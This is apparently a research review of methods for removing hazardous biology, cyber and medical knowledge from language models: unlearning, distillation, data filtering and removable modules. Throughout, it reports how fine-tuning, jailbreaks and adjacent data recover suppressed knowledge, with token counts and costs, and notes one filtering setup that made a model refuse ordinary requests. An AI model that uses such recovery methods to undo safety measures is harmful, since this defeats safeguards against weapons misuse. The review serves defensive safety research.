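A low test score is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed from a model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so it removes nothing from them. It still lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Cyber from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below the score that RMU reached on the same model, while the MMLU score fell by less than one percentage point.

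Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in their RMU models by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to pick the right answer from the activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. But RMU scrambles those activations, so the knowledge could still be in the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore began with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, then $U$ has removed the fact only if

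$$I\left(U(\theta);\,Y\right) = 0$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Analysing the unlearned weights alone, by any method, should not improve someone's chance of working out the year.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large network, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Retraining on one event's year can't teach the model another's, so any recovery on the test facts had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

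They applied this test to three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. They chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain domain by at most 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because a model with no knowledge would still get about 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

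Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. On the set of historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain domain, the knowledge they wanted to keep, had fallen to 25%. Retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the dates that RMU was supposed to remove.

Facts that a model learned through fine-tuning gave a different result. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people, then used unlearning methods to try to remove them. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never trained on the birth years reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so there was probably little left to recover. After RMU, retraining still recovered most of the accuracy. Researchers often test unlearning on facts they have just added through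 fine-tuning, and this result suggests that such tests make some methods look more reliable than they are.

The test works only for separate facts, since nobody can split a skill such as programming into parts that don't help to relearn one another. Recovering facts is convincing evidence that they were still in the model, but failing to recover them wouldn't prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different way. Later work hasn't overturned the result. Rathi and Radford still report that a few steps of fine-tuning defeat current unlearning methods, and they found filtering the pretraining data ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

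### Distilling a suppressed model into a new one

Unlearned models might relearn quickly simply because their outputs don't closely match those of a model that never learned the content. Lee and colleagues tested this by making the match almost perfect. They pretrained an "oracle" on English alone, using the same design as their 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialised network to match the oracle in the same way.

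All three models now behaved almost identically. Lee and colleagues then trained each of them on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and repeated this at ten learning rates to find the fastest recovery. The copy of the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the network that had started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The results were similar for multiplication and division in the models with 300 million parameters.

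The starting point matters because the training loss depends only on how closely the model's outputs match the oracle's. Once they match, the loss is zero and the weights stop changing. Many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, and training tends to settle on one near where it began. The bilingual model began with the ability to process Korean, and a small change in how later layers use that processing can be enough to hide it. A randomly initialised network has no such ability to hide, and the oracle's outputs teach it very little Korean.

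In practice, a developer doesn't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed Korean with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU, then used ordinary distillation to train a randomly initialised student on the suppressed model's outputs. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model pretrained on English alone.

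The student's quality depends on its teacher's. In the arithmetic experiments, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of the forget problems right and only 62% of the retain problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU student was also less robust than the MaxEnt student, though more robust than its own teacher.

The method needs very little labelled text. The labelled examples for unlearning amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation text needed no labels. Computation is the larger burden, because the student was trained for as many updates as the original model was in pretraining.

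To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model instead of starting from a fully random network. Their method, called UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the suppressed model to replace. The student then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it has regained most of its performance on the retain domain. More damage makes the hidden knowledge harder to restore but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at a reported 60% to 80% of the compute.

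That figure compares training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds about a third to the computation per token when teacher and student are the same size. Including this extra computation would remove at least half of the saving. The remaining advantage is that the developer doesn't have to label the whole corpus.

UNDO did less well on a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B. It made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. When Lee and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.6, a value that had worked well in their small models, the MMLU score after distillation was 25%, which is chance level.

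Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% as many as Gemma's pretraining. This is plausible, since their language model needed about 35% of its pretraining corpus to recover at the same setting. The same share for Gemma would be about 700 billion tokens, and they didn't test whether that would be enough. The approach makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one and can add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

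### When suppression is enough

Suppression takes far less compute than another pretraining run. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, gradient difference and MaxEnt took 100 steps to suppress Korean and 10 to suppress multiplication and division. A developer can also revise the suppression later or vary it by user. Methods that act only while the model runs are the easiest to reverse, because they don't change the weights.

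Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require complete removal, because making knowledge very hard to reach may be enough. However, it is difficult to check that the knowledge is that hard to reach. Dang and colleagues found that RMU models withstood jailbreak attacks, but Deeb and Roger cite work in which attacks written by people succeeded where many automated ones had failed.

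Suppression is therefore easier to defend for a closed-weight model, as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and controls who can fine-tune them. Customers with fine-tuning access might remove the suppression without meaning to, because fine-tuning a model for a seemingly unrelated task can undo it, as Jain and colleagues warn.

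## Filtering content out of the training data

Filtering aims to keep knowledge out of the weights, so that an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering something hidden. In experiments since 2025, filtering has consistently been harder to undo than unlearning. Reported figures for how much text it takes to undo filtering range from a hundred thousand tokens to more than 300 million, partly because researchers have measured recovery in different ways.

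### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats in two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, they had a large Llama model extract terms from 15,231 research papers on hazardous topics, then check that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, almost 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training set.

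The list includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", so it flags a lot of ordinary biology. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The second stage is a classifier called ModernBERT-Large, which reviews the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other kinds of text. They removed a whole document if any part of it scored about 0.01 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

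The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword list flags, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. The two-stage version removes less. Building and running it took 0.83% as much computation as training one of the models. About two thirds of that was for labelling and generating classifier examples with Llama, while running the finished classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the training computation.

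### What the filtered models didn't learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and worked questions. For the filtered models, they used some text twice to reach the same total.

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the options, so O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the remaining 868. In a second test, they showed the model each question without the options and compared the probabilities it assigned to the answers, corrected for length. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

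| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When each answer was scored separately, the filtered models performed at about chance. On multiple choice, they kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage may come from general biology that the filter was right to leave in, and some from shortcuts remaining in the questions. The filtered models were probably not just less used to the format, because training on almost 100,000 other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both a filtered and an unfiltered model by two percentage points.

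These models had modest general abilities, with an MMLU score of 45%, far below that of Chinchilla in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio. A more capable model might infer more of the missing biology from the remaining data, and this experiment can't rule that out.

### Teaching the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 hazardous-topic papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much fine-tuning, while the best post-training safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much.

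They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, the activation-scrambling method, but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. That is good evidence that the two kinds of model differ internally, since unrelated text can disturb a mechanism that hides knowledge but can't supply missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run a few thousand more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than compute, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But that price includes writing the questions and covering topics other than biology, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. Their argument is stronger for knowledge that is not in published papers.

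O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. This had little effect on the models' resistance to fine-tuning attacks and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

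### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the hazardous papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. The combination also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than either method did alone. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

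O'Brien and colleagues argue that search tools may add little danger, because someone who can find the right document could read it without the model. This is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so when a user has many papers and can't tell which matter or how they fit together. Their test didn't cover the second case.

The same weakness could be useful in a closed-weight model, because the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of hazardous research only for vetted users, without keeping two sets of weights.

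### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They scored each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained pairs of models on the filtered and unfiltered text. They give the models' size only as "medium". Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a 33% relative reduction.

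The reduction is measured from chance, which is 25% for these questions. The share of the original advantage that remained was

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

so filtering removed a third of it. Another way to read the scores is to suppose that a model knows some answers and guesses the rest. The unfiltered model would then know 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one 7.7%. Both figures are small, and the absolute drop is only 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction would be 25% or 41%.

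On the same scale, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the advantage on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and their unfiltered model started with about twice as much advantage. But both experiments left a good part of the measured knowledge in place.

Chen and colleagues saw no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose at the filtering threshold they chose. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The results for mathematics were too noisy to show a clear trend.

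Chen and colleagues' most useful finding for other developers may be that a classifier's test score is a poor substitute for pretraining a model on the filtered text, which is more expensive. They compared several classifiers on synthetic documents using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Using the small model first and Sonnet to check what it flagged should have been more accurate, but models trained on text filtered this way knew slightly more about weapons than those trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

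They didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When only one paragraph of a document is dangerous, removing the whole document discards harmless text, and keeping it leaves the dangerous paragraph in the training data. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the closest subject the models should retain.

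Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder to label single tokens. This tool breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret, and Claude picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Neighbouring tokens only had to activate one weakly, so that the label would cover the phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on a labelled sample. It reads text in both directions, because "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term depending on context.

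The experiments used the labels in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't count their loss, so the model is never trained to predict them. In "the nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", the model still sees the medical phrase when it learns to predict "before lunch". Removal also ignores the loss on medical tokens, but replaces them with a placeholder so the model never sees them. Masking keeps sentences intact, but lets the model learn something about medical words by using them as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

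Among models with 521 million parameters and the same loss on medicine, those trained on token-filtered text had lower loss on biology than those trained on document-filtered text. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered these larger models' scores on biology questions, but Rathi and Radford found no effect on questions about the rest of science and the humanities.

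Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token removal, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. When developers scale parameters and text together, model size grows with the square root of compute. A 7,000-fold reduction therefore corresponds to a model with about 21 million parameters, and a 30-fold reduction to one with about 330 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating the trend to smaller models.

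The slowdown overstates how much training an attacker would need to restore the medical knowledge. It compares models trained from scratch on ordinary web text, whereas an attacker starts with a model already trained on English and fine-tunes it only on medical text. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, token removal took about 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, the unlearning method that redirects activations. Loss masking took 3 times as many and document filtering 1.5 times. Token removal was therefore about nine times as robust as document filtering, not hundreds of times.

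Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples that a classifier misses. They randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels to imitate a worse one, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold for removing tokens and training a larger model on what is left, though the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. Other researchers have changed the training process so that it tolerates missed labels.

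### Suppression during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. It first filters out the most medical documents, 20% of the corpus by tokens, and pretrains on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. The main experiments use three or five times the current learning rate for this step. Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but during pretraining the ordinary steps that follow can repair much of the damage to other subjects.

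Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients and use them to adjust each step. When Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary and suppression steps share these averages, the loss on medicine rose much further, but nearly all of the extra rise disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the models became far worse at biology. They therefore kept separate averages for the two kinds of step.

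They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model. At one billion parameters, the results were as follows, with changes in loss measured against the unfiltered model before the attack:

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
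| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone, up from 3 times at 113 million parameters. DETER hurt performance on biology more than document filtering did, but less than the other two methods. Document filtering also hurt performance on biology, with no sign of damage on general text.

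The advantage is largest early in the attack. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, or 0.08% of the pretraining budget. By then the DETER and token-removal models did about equally well on medical questions, though DETER was still behind the model with document filtering alone. They pretrained only one model per setting and studied only medicine, so it is not certain that the gap would keep growing with model size. They acknowledge that even 2.09 million tokens is a small amount, at 0.01% of the pretraining data.

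### Why 0.10 million and 300 million can both be right

The effect of document filtering lasted for 305 million tokens in one experiment and 0.10 million in another. The experiments measured recovery in different ways, so the two results do not contradict each other.

The most important difference is that O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured average loss on medical papers. Most tokens in a medical paper are not medical facts. A model can lower its loss by learning that papers have methods sections and report confidence intervals, and by learning how they cite other work. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers, which can teach a model the style of medical writing but only a tiny part of medicine. The quick recovery in loss suggests that much of the gap was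 style, or knowledge that the filter had left in.

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, an attacker also had less medical knowledge to restore. The unfiltered model that set the target had about one billion parameters and was trained on some 20 billion tokens, so it had learned less medicine than a model with 6.9 billion parameters would learn from 550 billion tokens.

The filters also differed. Medicine overlaps with biology, nutrition and much of the news, so a document filter that removes 20% of the corpus still leaves plenty of medical content. O'Brien and colleagues targeted a narrower subject with a keyword list that caught nearly all of the hazardous documents in their tests.

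A model reached its target at 0.10 million, whereas 305 million is where O'Brien and colleagues stopped, so the second figure doesn't show how much training full recovery would take. Nobody has applied both tests to the same filtered model, so the size of each effect is unknown. The 0.10 million figure is useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but it shouldn't be taken as the amount of training needed to restore dangerous knowledge.

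### Protein models

Developers have also filtered the training data of biological models that process sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) or DNA instead of words. The open-weight model ESM3 was trained without proteins from a large set of viruses, and Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how durable filtering is. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters using the design of ESM-2, an open protein model. During training, the model learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together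 made up 4.8% of the entries.

This raised the loss on viral proteins and left the loss on other proteins almost unchanged. The models also became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues scored this by the correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement. At 3 billion parameters, the correlation fell by 0.12 on average. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for over three quarters of the increase in loss, while predictions for influenza and its relatives barely got worse.

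Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the loss to the unfiltered model's level. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rises with model size, and was only about $15 for the model with 650 million parameters.

Judging by the reported computation, the largest model's recovery took roughly a billion tokens. That is three times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, but it cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one of O'Brien and colleagues' attack runs at about $50. Computation is cheap at this model size, so needing hundreds of millions of tokens is not a serious obstacle.

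| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | about 20 billion | 315 billion |
| Removed | 8.42% of documents, on biological threats | 20% of tokens, in medical documents | 4.8% of entries, viral proteins and relatives |
| Test of recovery | Questions about facts | Loss on medical papers | Loss on viral proteins |
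| Fine-tuning | Resisted 305 million tokens | Recovered after 0.10 million | Recovered after roughly 1 billion |

The difficulty of getting the right data is therefore the main protection for a filtered model of this size. Viral protein sequences are largely public and need little preparation, so protein models get little of this protection. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because a model trained without one viral family learned little about it from the others.

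Yet an attacker may be able to recover part of the ability without any forbidden data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the strictly filtered model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, but an attacker cares about the filtered model's absolute performance. Scale, an AI company, studied models such as Evo 2 with several universities and research groups. It likewise reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers after filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

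None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Predicting a hidden amino acid falls far short of designing a dangerous virus, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the two.

### Whether models need bad examples

Some researchers object that a model has to see bad material to learn to reject it. Their evidence comes mostly from toxic text, such as insults and slurs. Rathi and Radford report that Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) both found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly. O'Brien and colleagues add that models trained on filtered data in the paper by Li and colleagues, and in another by Maini and colleagues, were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts, even after safety training.

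O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to attack. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model can still produce an insult after filtering, because no filter will remove ordinary words and an ordinary understanding of people, but it can't produce the details of a laboratory procedure that appears in only a few documents unless it has seen those details or can work them out. This explanation fits the results so far, though nobody has tested it by filtering both kinds of content from the same corpus.

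Rathi and Radford tested the objection on knowledge. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried new examples of both. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusing only requires the model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxic language is harder because the words are familiar and only their use is toxic. The explanation also predicts that filtered models should be worse at telling two unfamiliar subjects apart, and Rathi and Radford confirmed this with neurology and infectious disease. A developer would have trouble getting the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

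The effect of refusal training depends on how the developer filters the data. With loss masking, the model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. With document filtering, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to distinguish them. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, as did Chen and colleagues, and neither group tested refusal training on the models it pretrained. A developer who uses this method should check that the finished assistant still answers harmless questions.

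## Storing knowledge in parts that can be removed

Filtering requires developers to catch unwanted text before training and to pretrain a separate model for each set of knowledge they want. Some newer designs are meant to avoid both problems. The developer trains the model on the full corpus but steers chosen knowledge into a part that can later be deleted or disconnected. That part may be a group of neurons, a bank of extra parameters or a database outside the network.

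### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. The network makes its predictions, and the training algorithm works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking part of this backward calculation for chosen text. Where the network computes an activation $a$, they replace it with

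$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

The function $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the training algorithm treat a value as a constant without changing the value, so $a'$ always equals $a$ and the network's predictions stay the same. Learning proceeds as usual if the mask $m$ is 1, but if $m$ is 0, no gradient passes back through $a$ and the example can't change the parameters that produced $a$. A developer can set the masks by topic to control which neurons learn from which text.

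Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model that learned to write children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the total. The researchers added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model so that most of the learning from chosen tokens in the forest stories happened in those neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

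When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, because a filter leaves every unlabelled story in the training data. But the model also became worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. When every forest story was labelled, filtering made the removed knowledge hardest to restore by retraining. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for its general damage, gradient routing did no better than RMU, an unlearning method that redirects activations.

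Cloud and colleagues also tested a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion affected much more than virology. They repaired the model with 32 steps on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology papers. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Retraining on two papers is a very weak attack compared with retraining on thousands, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

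### Why unlabelled text can end up in the removable part

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled forest stories creates features in the removable neurons that help to predict any text about forests. Those neurons are also active when the network processes an unlabelled forest story, so the network already predicts the story fairly well. The remaining error is small, so the other neurons get little training signal to learn the same features.

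A comparison with an older design called DEMix supports this explanation. DEMix has separate blocks of neurons for forget and retain text, and only one is active at a time. An unlabelled forest story goes to the retain block, so the forget block can't help to predict it. Deleting the forget block removed forest knowledge only when every forest story had a label.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption more directly, using an improved method called selective gradient masking. They calculate the whole gradient as usual, then set it to zero for all the permanent parameters before updating the model on forget text. This disturbs training less than blocking the backward calculation partway. It also stops labelled forget text from changing any permanent parameter. The method treats text in three ways:

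| Label | Removable parameters during prediction | Parameters that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Active | Removable only |
| None | Active | All |
| Retain | Zero | Permanent only |

Training on retain text with the removable parameters set to zero prepares the network to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The removable part of each layer was 64 of its 2,048 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the permanent parameters,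 whereas filtering that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it was at most 2%, even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish text would mostly change the trained model's removable parameters. This is good evidence for absorption, but the two languages share few words, so they are probably easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology.

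### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In their harder test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. One filter removed only these articles, while a stricter one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted the losses into compute penalties to make them easier to compare. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training compute.

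| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |
| RMU | not given | not given | not given | 13 million |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because filtering freed compute for training on more general text. Selective masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it affected related subjects much more than the simple biology filter did.

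Undoing the deletion took about two thirds as much biology text as the corpus contained. But the masked model was also slightly worse in general, which may have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the point where their loss on general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to recover as the model with the simple biology filter, but its loss on biology fell faster at first. Shilov and colleagues suggest that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

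The method also produces two models from one training run, one with the removable part and one without it. In the main experiment, the complete model was poor at biology, with an 85% penalty, because the few removable parameters had to learn nearly all of it. Enlarging the removable part and letting biology text also update some shared parameters reduced this penalty to 30%. But more biology knowledge then remained after deletion, with a penalty of 88%, compared with 99% under the stricter separation. A developer who wants a good biology model for vetted users may therefore have to accept more biology knowledge remaining in the public model.

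### Modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method called GRAM for developers who want several versions. It adds small modules beside the feed-forward block in each layer, the group of neurons that processes each token separately. For input $h$, the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h) + \sum_{i>1} m_i E_i(h)$$

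$E_1$ is the shared block, which is always active. Each other $E_i$ is the module for one subject, and $m_i$ is 1 if the developer has switched that subject on and 0 otherwise.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Virology text always updated the virology module but updated the shared parameters only half the time. On general text, a random module was active one time in five, so that the shared parameters learned to work with and without modules.

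The modules could be combined freely, giving 16 possible versions. Roland and colleagues compared five of these with separate filtered models, which together took five times as much compute to train. GRAM closely matched the filtered models on both retained and removed subjects.

When half the training text was unlabelled, GRAM's loss on removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model given 60% of the training compute. With filtering, the loss matched that of a model given 85%. GRAM was clearly better, but 60% is still a lot. Part of that 60% reflects general language skills, which also help a model predict virology papers.

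A simpler method did about as well when all the text had labels. It pretrains a model on text without the sensitive subjects, freezes it, and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each subject. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and missing labels hurt this method as much as they hurt filtering.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering up to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more knowledge as the models grew. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and they regard the largest GRAM model's score on retained virology as an anomaly. Their retraining attack used about 0.5 million tokens per subject, whereas undoing selective masking in a much smaller model took 92 million.

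### Neurons for individual documents

A separate module for every document would make the network enormous. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, solved this by letting documents share neurons in different combinations. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia's roughly six million articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others, of which each article activates 100. A random number generator seeded with the article's title selects the 100, so an article always gets the same ones.

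A fact that appears in only one article tends to end up in that article's neurons, because other articles rarely activate them and so rarely overwrite what they store. Facts that appear in many articles end up in the shared neurons, and no one has to label either kind.

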